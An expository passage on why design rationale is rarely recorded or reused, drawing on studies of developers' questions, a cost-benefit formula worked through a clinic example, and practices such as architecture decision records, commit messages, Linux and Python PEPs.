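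The same mismatch is worse for design rationale. A subordinate who keeps a calendar at least avoids some clashes next week, but a designer who records a reason may have left the company before anyone reads it. Buckingham Shum and colleagues accept Grudin's argument and write that no designer will record good reasons just to help "a possibly unknown person at an unknown point in the future".

Grudin saw the same mismatch in reverse with recorded voice messages. Speaking is quicker than typing, so the sender saves time, but the listener cannot skim a recording or easily find a passage again. Capturing design reasons with little effort has the same drawback, because a person who leaves a pile of raw recordings makes more work for whoever has to search through them.

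Fischer and colleagues describe one case without the mismatch. In 1984 they hired a physician to work full time on an issue network about health care policy, using their MIKROPLIS program. In 11 weeks he wrote the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages, and he believed he could not have done it any other way. The network was his product, whereas for people designing something else, building one was extra work, which many declined to do because the effort exceeded the immediate benefit.

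This kind of mismatch need not be permanent. Duckert and Bjørn (2024), in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, observed work at two companies and found that group software had become essential infrastructure and part of the daily routine. Grudin had suggested in 1988 that the best solution was for every user of such software to benefit directly. Tools for recording design reasons have rarely given a direct benefit to the people who do the recording.

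Grudin later also argued, according to Horner and Atwood, that some projects have good business reasons not to explore and record their options early on, even if the record would be valuable later. The work takes scarce people away from the product and may make the company miss its chance in the market. This argument applies best to off-the-shelf software, which may fail within a year and never need maintenance. Careful early records are much easier to justify for a system built for one customer who will use it for twenty years.

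### Five barriers and a formula

Horner and Atwood sort the obstacles to design rationale into five classes. Only one concerns recording, because a reason has to pass from one person to another and can be lost at any stage.

| Barrier | What goes wrong | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Designers can't think of every option, so the record is always incomplete | Nobody considered keeping the appointment but removing the patient's name |
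| Capture | People leave reasons out, by accident or on purpose | The team doesn't mention the receptionist's mistake |
| Retrieval | The writer can't predict what a later reader will look for | The reason is filed under "billing", and the programmer searches for "privacy" |
| Usage | The reader can't tell whether an old reason applies to a new problem | The clinic now has a second insurer with different rules |
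| Organisational | The people who are meant to use the system don't accept it | The employer rewards finished features and not written reasons |

A simple formula combines most of these obstacles with the cost of writing.

Net value of a record = n × f × [r × b − (1 − r) × h] − c − m

The letters have the following meanings:

- n is the number of later occasions on which somebody needs the record, on average.
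- f is the chance that this person finds it.
- r is the chance that the record is right when the person reads it.
- b is the time the record saves if it is right.
- h is the time it costs the reader if it is wrong.
- c is the time it takes to write.
- m is the time it takes to keep up to date.

By this measure, a record is worth making if the result is above zero. The retrieval barrier lowers f. The usage barrier lowers r and b, because a reader may apply a reason that no longer holds or spend time checking whether it does. The capture barrier raises c when people work hard to overcome it and lowers r when they don't.

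This example uses plausible values that don't come from any study. One record in five is needed once (n = 0.2). The person who needs it has an even chance of finding it (f = 0.5), and the record is right 70% of the time (r = 0.7). A correct record saves two hours (b = 120 minutes), and a wrong one wastes an hour (h = 60). Writing a record takes 15 minutes, and maintaining it takes 2.

A correct record saves its reader 120 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60. If 70% of records are correct, a reader who finds one saves 0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 60 = 66 minutes on average. But somebody needs and finds a given record only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 times on average, so it saves 6.6 minutes. It takes 17 minutes of work, so the net loss is 10.4 minutes. The writer spends 15 of those 17 minutes and gets none of the time saved.

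With these numbers, if readers always found the record, it would return 13.2 minutes, and if it were always right, it would return 12. Either improvement alone would still return less than the 17 minutes spent writing the record, but both together would return 24. Alternatively, the team could come out ahead by cutting the writing time to less than 4.6 minutes.

The result also depends heavily on the stakes. Without a correct record, the clinic might break the insurer's rule and have to reconstruct its files. If the record would save two working days (960 minutes) by preventing this, the return rises to 65.4 minutes and the record is well worth making. A few decisions clearly deserve a record, even though the average one may not. Even for those, the writer loses 15 minutes and someone else benefits, which is Grudin's first argument. His second argument is about n, which falls to 0.05 if only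 one product in four survives long enough for anyone to maintain it. Our original record then returns less than two minutes.

The formula weights every minute equally, although fifteen minutes are far harder to spare the night before a launch than in a quiet week. It also omits the risk to someone who writes down an awkward truth and anything the designers gain while making the record.

### Can live mapping pay for itself?

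Compendium's makers, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, base their defence of argument mapping on that last omission. They aim for "value now, value later", meaning that the record should help the people in the meeting immediately, and any help to a later reader is a bonus. They use Conklin's Dialogue Mapping because the facilitator at the shared screen takes over most of the unbundling, classifying, naming and structuring, and the participants can correct the result straight away.

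They also dispute that interruption is always harmful. People who are talking past each other may benefit from slowing down to look at a map. Criticism of an item on a screen seems less personal than criticism of the colleague who suggested it. They report that participants eventually become unhappy if the facilitator doesn't map what they said, because a point on the screen is harder to ignore when the group decides. If so, participants want the record for their own reasons, and Grudin's mismatch largely disappears.

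This fits the clients' satisfaction with the sessions at NYNEX, though nobody has measured the benefit in minutes.

The defence also depends on having enough good facilitators. Compendium's makers say that beginners can use the program for their own notes within days, but that most people need longer before they can map a meeting with confidence. Beginners can manage in predictable meetings if they have a template. A heated meeting without a clear structure may need an expert, and Rittel designed IBIS for that sort of meeting. The makers acknowledge that not everyone who takes their two-day course goes on to use the method at work.

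A rough calculation shows how much time live mapping must save to be worthwhile. Two days of training take 16 working hours. If one trainee in ten keeps mapping and goes on to map 100 meetings, that comes to 1.6 hours of training per mapped meeting, most of it spent on people who gave up. In a one-hour meeting with eight participants, mapping must save each of them about 12 minutes to make up for the training, and another 7 or 8 to make up for the facilitator's hour. Few routine meetings could save 20 minutes in every hour, but a meeting that settled a dispute which would otherwise have taken three more meetings would easily save enough. Live mapping therefore looks worthwhile for difficult decisions that involve many people, but not as a general way of recording reasons.

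The two kinds of value may also compete. Horner and Atwood argue that a tool for helping designers think and a tool for informing later readers sometimes have conflicting aims. A group in the middle of an argument needs only a few words on the screen, because everyone has just heard the rest. "Last year's mess" would be a good enough label for the people at the clinic's meeting, but a programmer who joined this year would need a paragraph, and writing it would hold up the discussion.

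Live mapping also covers only decisions that people make together in a meeting. Many design decisions come up in informal situations where, as Horner and Atwood note, recording the reasons isn't feasible. McCall's students stopped explaining themselves as soon as they began to draw. A programmer who sets the retention period alone at her desk has no facilitator, and spending fifteen minutes writing down why she chose 30 wouldn't help a group of colleagues understand each other better.

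## Did anyone need the reasons later?

The programmer's fifteen minutes are well spent only if somebody later wants to know why she chose 30. Researchers who built capture systems mostly assumed somebody would, but in 1993 James Herbsleb and Eiji Kuwana published a count of the questions software designers asked one another, and very few were about reasons.

### Questions in design meetings

In *Preserving Knowledge in Design Projects*, Herbsleb and Kuwana studied 38 design meetings at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, and three videotaped meetings in the United States. They coded each question by the kind of information the speaker wanted. In the clinic, "Does deleting an appointment also cancel the text reminder?" would be a "what" question, "How will the program find appointments that are due for erasure?" a "how" question, and "Why 30 days and not seven?" a "why" question. The share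 of "what" questions varied between 55% and 69%, while the share of "why" questions stayed at about 6%. Most questions were about requirements, mainly what the software was supposed to do.

On this evidence, a team with time to write down only one thing should record what the system must do rather than the arguments. That would weaken the case for IBIS and QOC, which were designed to record arguments.

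But these were design meetings, held while the software was still being developed, and the people who had made the earlier decisions were often in the room and still remembered their reasons. Design rationale was supposed to help a stranger who has to change the system years later. Counting questions also misses the reasons that colleagues give without being asked. And the count depends on which questions the researchers classify as asking for reasons, since "What are the 30 days for?" is also a request for a reason.

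### Questions about existing software

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, came closer to studying that reader. They watched 17 developers at Microsoft for about 90 minutes each, many of them on teams that were fixing bugs. They asked each developer to talk as if a newcomer were shadowing them, noted every search for information, and sorted the searches into 21 kinds, one of which was "Why was this code implemented this way?"

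Developers needed the reasons in specific situations, such as when they found a variable with a suspicious value. They had to know whether the original designer had expected that value and chosen to ignore it, or had never thought of it. The code looks the same either way, but it is a mistake only if the designer never thought of the value.

The counts come from Venolia's slides, *The Next IDE* (2010). The table shows five of the questions. A search counts as failed if the developer postponed it or gave up.

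| Question | Share of all lookups | Searches that failed | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What have my coworkers been doing? | 14% | 14% | 11 minutes |
| What code caused this program state? | 10% | 61% | 21 minutes |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 9% | 15% | 21 minutes |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 9% | 41% | 49 minutes |
| Why was this code implemented this way? | 6% | 44% | 21 minutes |

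"Why" questions accounted for 19 of the 302 lookups, about the same share as in Herbsleb and Kuwana's meetings. Including developers' checks for mistakes in their own new code, which the slides omit, would lower the share slightly. The units differ, so the match is partly luck, but neither count supports the idea that people who work on software spend much of their day asking for reasons.

Developers did have trouble finding the reasons. Of 18 searches for a reason, they completed five, postponed seven and gave up on one. The other five were still going when the observer left. Of the 13 searches with a known outcome, eight (62%) failed. By contrast, developers usually found out what the program was supposed to do. These are small numbers, and all 18 searches came from six of the 17 developers.

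Developers turned to coworkers more than to any other source, and often got their answer from them. Ko and colleagues conclude that in most cases design knowledge existed only in people's heads. One developer complained about long meetings that ended in agreement: "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Fifteen of the 17 developers put off decisions at some point because they lacked knowledge about the design.

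Surveys at the same company had similar results. For *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006), LaToza, Venolia and DeLine asked developers to rate 19 possible problems. Understanding the rationale behind a piece of code ranked first, and 66% of the 104 software engineers who replied agreed that it was a serious problem for them. Asked about particular difficulties, 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to understand why code is implemented the way it is, compared with 62% for what it is trying to accomplish. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because "agree" included "somewhat agree" and only about one in six of the people invited to the first survey replied.

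For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), Thomas LaToza and Brad Myers asked 179 developers to list difficult questions they had recently asked. The developers listed 371 questions, most often about intent and rationale. Because LaToza and Myers asked only for hard questions, their result doesn't show how often developers ask for reasons.

Reasons rank lower when the question is how often people look for them. In *Backstory*, Venolia (2008) surveyed developers in a Microsoft division about why they search through source code. The strongest responses were for learning how to use a function and finding out how a piece of code works, with a weaker response for finding out why somebody had written it that way.

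So the studies conflict less than they seem to. People who work on software need reasons less often than other facts, but reasons are much harder to find. A record would make them easier to find, though its writer would have to accept that most entries may never be read.

Counts of questions probably also understate the need. Ko and colleagues noticed that developers were good at judging whether a search would succeed and dropped unpromising ones early. Somebody who has learned that nobody knows why the old code works as it does will stop asking. Other people don't realize they should ask. A programmer who shortens the clinic's 30 days to seven, for example, may see only an arbitrary number. She needs the record more than anybody, but she would not appear in any of these counts.

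### What counts as a reason?

*Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan and Servant, 2019) gives the most detailed account of what developers want. Al Safwan and Servant interviewed 20 developers about times they had tried to understand a commit, which is a set of changes to a program that a developer saves together, usually with a short message. Each developer first broke "rationale" into parts unaided, then criticised and extended a list of nine parts drawn from earlier papers. The researchers merged the results into 15 kinds of information and surveyed another 24 developers about them.

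| Group | Kinds of information | A question from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal, need, benefits | Why did the clinic want a delete button? |
| Design | Constraints, alternatives, reason for the selected alternative, dependencies | Why 30 days and not immediate erasure? |
| Execution | Committer, time, location, modifications, explanation of the modifications | Who set the period, and what else changed? |
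| Evaluation | Validation, maturity, side effects | What breaks if the period is shorter? |

This is a much broader idea of rationale than Rittel's. Only the design row closely resembles an IBIS map. Version control software automatically records who changed what and when. Three of the 20 interviewees removed alternatives from the list. One objected that "alternatives is not something that you actually implement".

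Of the 44 developers, 56% said they looked for the rationale behind a commit several times a week or more. Most could finish their work without it, but 31% said they would struggle and 7% said they could not finish. Slightly more than half usually spent less than ten minutes looking. In hard cases, 47% spent more than 30 minutes.

Only 11% said they rarely or almost never found what they wanted, which sounds far better than the results at Microsoft. Part of the gap comes from the broad definition, which includes easily found details such as a name and a date. Part may come from timing, because an observer would miss a search that a developer postponed and completed the next day. The 11% figure also relies on people's impressions of their own habits. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample may not resemble developers in general.

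Seventy per cent of the developers said they recorded rationale often or almost always, but the items they recorded least were alternatives, the reason for the selected alternative, constraints and the maturity of the code. On average, they looked for the last three several times a month, but for alternatives only several times a year. Alternatives and side effects were among the hardest items to find.

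The clinic's insurer is a constraint, and developers need to know about constraints fairly regularly but seldom write them down. Keeping appointments forever is a rejected alternative, which a later programmer would rarely ask about. If the team could record only one of them, it should record the insurer. IBIS and QOC devote much of their space to rejected options, so people using them had to write a lot that would rarely be read.

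*Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, 2022), a longer version of the work, identifies eight reasons why developers abandon a search for rationale, including staff changes. An interviewee in the earlier paper said he would give up completely if he found no record and the code's author had left the company or no longer wrote code. Developers need a written reason most when the person who knows it has gone, but by then nobody can supply it.

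None of these studies measured how often anyone needs the reason for a particular decision, which is *n* in the formula for a record's value. A developer may look for reasons every week for years and never need the reason for the 30 days.

### Reasons that people had already written down

Some searches failed even though the reasons had been written down. *Can Peer Code Reviews be Exploited for Later Information Needs?* (2008) describes code review at Microsoft, in which one developer checks another's changes. The reviewer asks about choices and the author defends them, so they state the reasons explicitly without any extra work. But the company's tools did little to keep these exchanges or help anyone find them later.

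In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits in five open-source projects, using the commit messages, discussions, problem reports and reviews connected with each one. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need behind it was more often in problem reports and in the discussions where developers propose changes, and no single type of document consistently contained the full rationale.

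One of Sun and colleagues' examples comes from OkHttp, a library for sending web requests. The developers wrote in the commit message only that they were dropping support for ALPN, a feature that lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. A comment in the code mentions a bug in Android 4.4. Two problem reports explain that the feature could crash a program, and one also discusses workarounds the developers considered. Anyone who read all four would have a fairly complete design rationale, including alternatives, although nobody had set out to write one. Sun and colleagues built an AI tool to gather such fragments, but a patient developer could do the same by hand.

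Open-source developers often work far apart and have to argue in writing. A team that works in one place writes down less of its reasoning, and the clinic's team, which settled the matter in a meeting, may have written down none.

### Did the records help when people had them?

Even when people want reasons, a record may not supply them in a useful form. In 1996 Laurent Karsenty tested this with designers who were reusing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. He gave them documents that described the solution and the reasons for its design decisions, then checked how many of their questions the documents answered. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the documents answered 41% of them.

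The answered questions included some about reasons and possible choices, and the unanswered ones included some about the properties of the interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. Someone taking over a design wants to know how it works as well as why it was designed that way, and a record of arguments covers only part of that. Still, 41% is a respectable share for one set of documents. The percentage doesn't show whether the documents helped the designers do better work, which would require a comparison with designers who didn't have them.

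Lars Bratthall, Enrico Johansson and Björn Regnell made that comparison in 2000, in *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?* Their experiment resembles the test the clinic could run on its own programmers. Seventeen people from industry and universities had to predict the effects of realistic changes to two complex systems of the kind that control machinery. Sometimes they had a document explaining why the system was structured as it was, and sometimes they didn't. People with the document were significantly faster and more often correct on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

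This is the most direct evidence that a record can help a stranger, and it comes from 17 people and one system out of two. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had the document written afterwards for people to use, so it was complete and the participants did not have to search for it. In terms of the earlier formula, the experiment measured the benefit of a record that the reader has already found and that is still correct.

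Two later experiments, with 75 master's students in total, addressed the narrower question of which parts of a full record are worth having. The students carried out different maintenance activities using a record divided into categories, such as assumptions and related requirements. An item's value depended significantly on its category, and the same category could be much more valuable for one activity than for another. Keeping only the items that the students needed at least half the time would reduce the record to about half its full size.

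Halving the work would help, but in the earlier example, the 15-minute record would still have taken more time to write than it saved. The writer would also have to know what the reader will be doing to choose which half to record. A programmer who expects others to fix bugs in the booking service might choose a different half from one who expects the clinic to change insurers.

### Working out the answer when somebody asks

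Mechanical engineers have the same difficulty. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) studied practising engineers as they modified existing designs. Ordinary documentation, such as blueprints and specifications, lacked some of the information the engineers wanted. They asked questions and made guesses, which they then tried to confirm or refute. Kuffner and Ullman proposed an intelligent design program that would capture the missing information, organise it and replay it to later engineers.

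In *Generative Design Rationale*, written in the early 1990s, Tom Gruber and Daniel Russell argued against replaying recorded answers, because designers can't foresee what later readers will ask and so will often record the wrong ones. For Gruber, a design rationale is an explanation that answers a question about why something is designed the way it is, so it need not exist until someone asks. He and Russell proposed that designers instead store the material from which a person or a program can work out the explanation, such as the requirements, the models used for calculations and the links between parts.

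This approach is well suited to designing a building's heating and ventilation. A typical design has about 150 quantities that influence one another, and physical laws, building codes and the client's requirements limit their values. An engineer might ask, for example, why a duct is 40 centimetres wide.

1. The program looks up everything that depends on the width, such as airflow, noise and the space above the ceiling.
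2. It recalculates the design with a narrower duct and finds that the air would move too fast and exceed the noise limit.
3. It tries a wider duct and finds that it would not fit above the ceiling.
4. It reports those two limits as the reasons for the width.

Nobody had to write down an argument about the duct, and the program could just as well answer a question no designer expected, such as what would happen if the owner lowered the ceiling. A design's history can help in the same way. People can often work out why a computer network is arranged oddly by seeing the order in which it grew, and the design software can save that history without any effort from the designer.

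Whoever builds the model has to do the work instead. Engineers may already have one, because they need it to size the ducts. A clinic has no equivalent model of its patients, staff and legal duties, and building one would take far longer than fifteen minutes.

A program that examined only the booking service could find the 30-day setting, list the code that depends on it and estimate how much storage deleted appointments take up. If it then tried seven days, the service would run as before, use less storage and delete patients' data sooner. These results all support the shorter period, so even a careful reconstruction would give the programmer reason to make the change that breaks the insurer's rule. That rule is in a contract, and nothing in the software depends on it until a charge is disputed.

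If the clinic had stored the contract with the code, the program could have detected the 30-day period in both and suggested the dispute window as a likely reason. The programmer would then have known to check before changing anything. The program still could not have determined whether the team chose 30 because of the contract or copied the number from an earlier project. It also could not have found that the team had considered privacy and given it less weight, or that the clinic had once lost a dispute because of a receptionist's mistake, since nobody had written those facts down.

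Ko and colleagues suggest recording design knowledge when someone asks for it, instead of trying to record everything in advance. The first programmer to wonder about the 30 days would ask a member of the original team and write the answer beside the setting. Effort then goes only to decisions that someone has needed to understand. The person writing has also just benefited from the answer, which reduces Grudin's mismatch.

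LaToza and colleagues found it "exceedingly rare" for developers who had tracked down a reason to write it down, so the next person had to repeat the search. Adding a comment meant checking the file out and back in, which could set off reviews and tests. Some developers also doubted that they knew enough to put the answer permanently in the code, or feared that a comment under their name would make them the expert on it.

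Asking first also works only if the programmer notices there is something to ask and somebody who remembers is still around. A programmer wouldn't think to ask about the insurer's rule, because 30 looks like an ordinary round number. Somebody has to leave a note about a constraint like that in advance. "Insurer may dispute charges for 30 days; see contract" takes less than a minute to write and records the one fact that no analysis of the software could recover.

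## How did the records age, and which kinds lasted?

The clinic's note, "Insurer may dispute charges for 30 days; see contract", explains a setting that may stay in the software for ten years. A record *decays* when changes to the design, the circumstances or the links to the record reduce its value. A kind of record can last in two senses: people may go on making it, or old examples may still be worth reading. Some kinds have done much better at one than the other.

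### Four kinds of decay

The table shows four later events that would each spoil the clinic's note.

| What changes | At the clinic | What a later programmer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Somebody raises the period to 60 days and leaves the note alone | A note about 30 days beside a setting of 60 |
| The reason | The contract with the insurer ends | A note and a setting that agree, and a rule nobody needs |
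| The link | The clinic moves its contracts to a new filing system | "See contract", but no contract |
| The context of the words | The clinic takes on a second insurer | A note about "insurer", with no way to tell which one |

A note that contradicts the setting warns the reader that something is wrong, but a note whose reason has expired gives no such warning. Suppose the contract ends in the third year, and the new insurer settles every charge on the day of the appointment. Nobody notices that the note is out of date, because the office manager who signed the papers doesn't read comments in software and the programmers don't read contracts. The service therefore goes on keeping deleted appointments for 30 days. A programmer who wants to shorten the period for privacy finds the note, concludes that the rule protects the clinic, and leaves it alone. Without the note, she might have tried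 seven days and done no harm. The clinic wanted to keep patients' data no longer than the insurer made necessary, but the outdated note now makes programmers less likely to shorten the period.

The formula for a record's value can be used to estimate how long this takes to matter. Suppose, as before, that a correct record saves its reader 120 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60. Once the chance that a record is right falls below one third, reading it wastes more time than it saves, on average. If every record starts out correct and 10% of those still correct expire each year, that happens after a little over ten years. If 20% expire each year, it happens after about five. These rates are only illustrative, but a record that was worth writing may not be worth trusting for the whole life of a long-lived system.

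The writer can help by adding the condition on which the reason depends, such as "Review this if we change insurers." People seem to do this rarely when the form doesn't ask for it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined the explanations that online platforms file in a European Union database when they remove content or restrict an account. The database has no field for what the decision depends on, or for three other things a later reader might want, such as how to challenge the decision. The free text covered any of the four in only two of 25 statements, each from a different platform. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work. Content moderators aren't designers, so this is only indirect evidence about design records.

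Links fail more visibly. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023) open *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* with an example from September 2016, when a programmer changed a test setting and explained it in a commit message with a link to a bug report in another project. Three days later a reviewer asked what the setting was for. The programmer replied three days after that, but by then the link was dead because the other project had disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers tried 6.7 million different links from commit messages and found that 70% no longer worked. That figure overstates the loss of reasons, because the most common dead addresses were connected with Subversion, an older system for storing code, and such links often just keep two copies of a program synchronized.

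Words can lose their context even faster than a link can break. The software company Simple Thread gives the example of a developer working on a branch, a separate copy of a program, with a name that mentions individual sort settings. She writes the message "Add scaffolding for settings panel integration", which is clear on that branch. Once the team merges the branch into the main program, readers can't tell from the message that the change concerns sorting. Writers find this hard to prevent because they have the missing context in mind as they write.

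### Architecture decision records

The best-known recent form of design rationale, the *architecture decision record* (ADR), is much smaller than an IBIS map. It is a text file of a page or two that states one important decision about a software system. Michael Nygard set out the form in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the software company Cognitect's website. He argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, while small ones have at least a chance. He also thought that a newcomer who can't find the reason for an old decision must blindly accept it or blindly change it. Nygard gave this version of the decision log its name and a simple template. *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that he did not invent the decision log itself.

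The clinic's record might look like this, with Nygard's five fields:

- **Title:** ADR 7: Retention of deleted appointments
- **Context:** The insurer may dispute a charge for 30 days, and we need the appointment record to reply. Patients who delete an appointment expect it to disappear.
- **Decision:** We will keep deleted appointments for 30 days and then erase them.
- **Status:** Accepted
- **Consequences:** We can answer any dispute from this insurer. For 30 days we hold data that the patient wanted gone. If the contract changes, we will need to revisit this period.

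The template has no field for rejected options, so immediate erasure and permanent storage are left out unless the writer mentions them. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls write in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) that records like Nygard's became popular because they are easy to adopt, but that they express less when a decision is complicated. This may suit many readers, since developers look for constraints more often than for alternatives.

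Nygard also proposed a rule for reversing decisions. The team writes a new record with a new number and leaves the old one unchanged, except to mark it "superseded" with a reference to its replacement. If the clinic later moves to 60 days, ADR 7 keeps its text and gains a pointer to, say, ADR 19. A reader who finds the old record first can see that it no longer applies and where to look instead. Maintenance takes very little work because the team has only one line to update.

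This rule handles design changes well, because whoever makes a new decision has an occasion to write a new record, but it helps much less when the reason for an existing decision expires. When the insurer's contract ends, nobody at the clinic makes a decision about retention, so nobody has cause to supersede ADR 7.

Decisions also depend on other decisions. In Content Publisher, a program for the British government's website, record 9 describes storing every edition of a document in the program's own database. That makes sense only because of an earlier decision, in record 2, to give the program its own database, but record 9 never mentions record 2. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, studied such dependencies in a sample of 60 decisions. Of the 58 they could classify, 16 were unwritten, so a team that reversed the earlier decision could not have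 found the later one by following references. Two AI models did the labelling, and a person who checked 32 of the labels agreed with 30.

The damage from this seems small so far. Sandulu and colleagues looked for records still in force that depended on a superseded one, and found only two or three. They checked only 30 of the 66 supersessions for unwritten dependencies, so they may have missed some. Their method also starts from decisions that a team has formally reversed, so it would miss the clinic's lapsed contract.

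### How many teams kept going?

Nygard's first report was favourable, but his colleagues had used the records for only about three months on a few projects. All of the six to ten developers who had passed through those projects said they appreciated the context the records gave.

Twelve years later, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) looked for ADRs in public GitHub projects for *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*. They searched for files containing the word "decision" in suitably named places and checked the results by hand, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which reused their data. They found 921 projects, which is few for a site of GitHub's size, though the number was growing every year. About half had between one and five records, and Buchgeher and colleagues think these teams had tried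 the idea without definitely adopting it.

Some of them may have had only five important decisions to record. Nygard meant the form only for decisions that affect the structure of a system, and a small program doesn't have many. But the pattern resembles that of the NYNEX trainees.

Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, counted 5,800 records in 921 projects drawn from earlier studies, about six per project. Sandulu and colleagues found 1,060 records, about 29 per project, in a narrower group of 36 projects that keep numbered records in a dedicated folder. So a minority of teams do keep up the practice. Buchgeher and colleagues found that in projects that used records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

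Upkeep is harder to judge. Twenty-nine of the 36 projects had superseded at least one record, which suggests that most teams of this kind know the rule and use it. But only about 6% of all their records had been superseded, and the files don't show whether the other decisions still held or had changed without anyone recording it. Another 283 records had no status that a program could read.

Santana Junior and colleagues found that about 63% of the architecture decision records they studied began with the status "accepted" or an equivalent. They see this as skipping the deliberation that such a record is supposed to capture, but the teams may have debated the decision in a meeting or online and then written up the result. A later reader can still learn the reasons for a decision from a record written this way. But writing it didn't help the team decide, which is one of the few immediate benefits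 of writing a record.

### Notes attached to each change

Commit messages are a much more established part of programmers' work than ADRs, because version control software normally prompts for one with every change. Stetsenko (2026) argues in *Lore* that they also age better than separate decision files. Each message stays with the exact change it describes, and later changes get their own messages, so nobody has to update old ones. The reason given in a message can still stop being valid, however. Stetsenko's proposal, which he has not yet tested, includes a command to list constraints that may be out of date.

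Developers often leave out the reason for a change even when they have a place to write it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, read 1,597 commit messages from five popular Java projects. About 56% explained both what changed and why. Another 28% explained only what changed, and about 4% explained neither, so roughly a third gave no reason. The share of messages with both parts ranged from 42% to 82% across the projects.

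Those figures are generous, because Tian and colleagues chose busy projects where they expected to find good messages. They also didn't penalise a message like "fix typo", since anyone can guess the reason, and they accepted a link to a discussion in place of a stated reason. They cite earlier research on more than 23,000 open-source projects, where about 14% of messages were empty. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of 97 papers, concludes that commit messages often lack necessary information. Some of the missing reasons are in other documents, as Sun and colleagues found, but the reader has to look for them.

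*Commit Message Matters* (Li and Ahmed, 2023) took linked discussions into account and found several problems that could prevent a link from supplying the reason for a change. It also found that the overall quality of commit messages fell over time, while developers believed they were writing better ones. Developers' own reports are therefore a poor guide to the state of their records, which casts some doubt on the surveys in which most said they usually recorded their reasons.

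Messages about security fixes have become less informative too. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, analysed 50,673 of them, written between 1999 and October 2025. Their program looked for details such as the name, type and severity of the weakness, which help people decide how urgently to install a fix but aren't a full design rationale. Messages that follow Conventional Commits, a popular format that puts a label such as "fix" at the start, were less informative than messages that don't. The format may not be the cause, since the projects that adopt it may differ in other ways. But a developer can satisfy it with a label and a few words, so it didn't guarantee better content.

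### Linux, where a change needs a reason

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is the best evidence that a large group can keep writing down its reasons over decades. Contributors send changes to a public mailing list, and maintainers decide which to accept. The project's guidelines ask for the motivation behind each change and its effect on the kernel.

Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024), in *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, read the messages for 366 changes to one kernel component, which shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. All but about four messages gave a reason for the change. On average, about 60% of the sentences in a message gave a reason, and this share stayed roughly the same from 2005 to 2022. So the decline that Li and Ahmed found elsewhere is not inevitable.

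But Dhaouadi and colleagues chose a component where they expected good explanations. They counted single words such as "fix" or "cleanup" as reasons, and when the three readers disagreed, one vote could be enough to count something as a reason. A follow-up, *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025), used a program trained on those labels to examine five Linux components, including the original one, and found reasons in 85% to 99% of messages. That is still well above the roughly two-thirds in the Java projects, though the two groups of researchers defined a reason differently.

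Linux's careful commit messages may be due to its maintainers, who can reject a change that nobody has justified, or to a long tradition of writing them, which newcomers can learn by reading old messages. The studies don't prove that the maintainers are responsible, because they cover only accepted changes and can't show how many were rejected for lack of a reason. Maintainers also accepted a few unexplained changes. Islam and Zacchiroli found that security messages from operating-system projects, including Linux, were generally more informative than others, which fits either explanation.

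### Python's proposals and Rolls-Royce's charts

Larger changes to the programming language Python go through a heavier process. Since 2000, anyone proposing one has had to write a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, and defend it in public. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, made the final decision until 2018, and an elected council has done so since 2019. The PEP's author describes the change, explains the motivation and responds to objections. Under PEP 1, the guide to the process, the author should also list rejected ideas and the reasons against them, partly so that people don't raise them again.

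This makes the rejected options useful right away, which they weren't in most design rationale systems. Somebody will probably bring one up in next week's discussion, and the author can point to the list instead of arguing the case again.

The Python project also keeps rejected proposals. In PEP 3103, van Rossum suggested adding a switch statement, a compact way to choose between several actions. He rejected it in 2007 after a show of hands at a conference found little support. The proposal and the options he had considered were still available when Python adopted a related but more powerful feature in 2021. After a decision, a PEP becomes a historical document that people no longer substantially revise. Python's manuals describe how the language currently works, so a PEP's author doesn't have to keep it accurate for ever.

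Engineers at Rolls-Royce found a practical use for the old IBIS notation. Their tool, the Design Rationale editor (DRed), came out of work with researchers at the University of Cambridge. It charts the issues, answers and arguments of IBIS, and uses colours to show which answers the designer has accepted or rejected. Engineers draw the charts themselves as they work on a problem, so they don't need a facilitator. The setting probably helped. An aircraft engine stays in service for decades, and its makers have to explain their choices to colleagues and regulators. Someone is therefore far more likely to need the record than in most software projects, and mistakes are far more serious.

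### What kept people writing?

ADRs and commit messages are much shorter than IBIS maps, which makes them easier to start, but a short form doesn't give people a reason to continue. Half of the projects that tried the one-page ADR stopped at five or fewer, while people have been writing PEPs, which often run to thousands of words, for more than 25 years.

Making the record part of work people already do has a stronger effect, and it explains why commit messages are everywhere. But a third of the messages in Tian and colleagues' sample gave no reason, so a regular prompt doesn't always produce a rationale. Some teams have written dozens of ADRs even though no software requires one before it accepts a change. Several people were involved in those projects, which suggests that colleagues can do some of the prompting.

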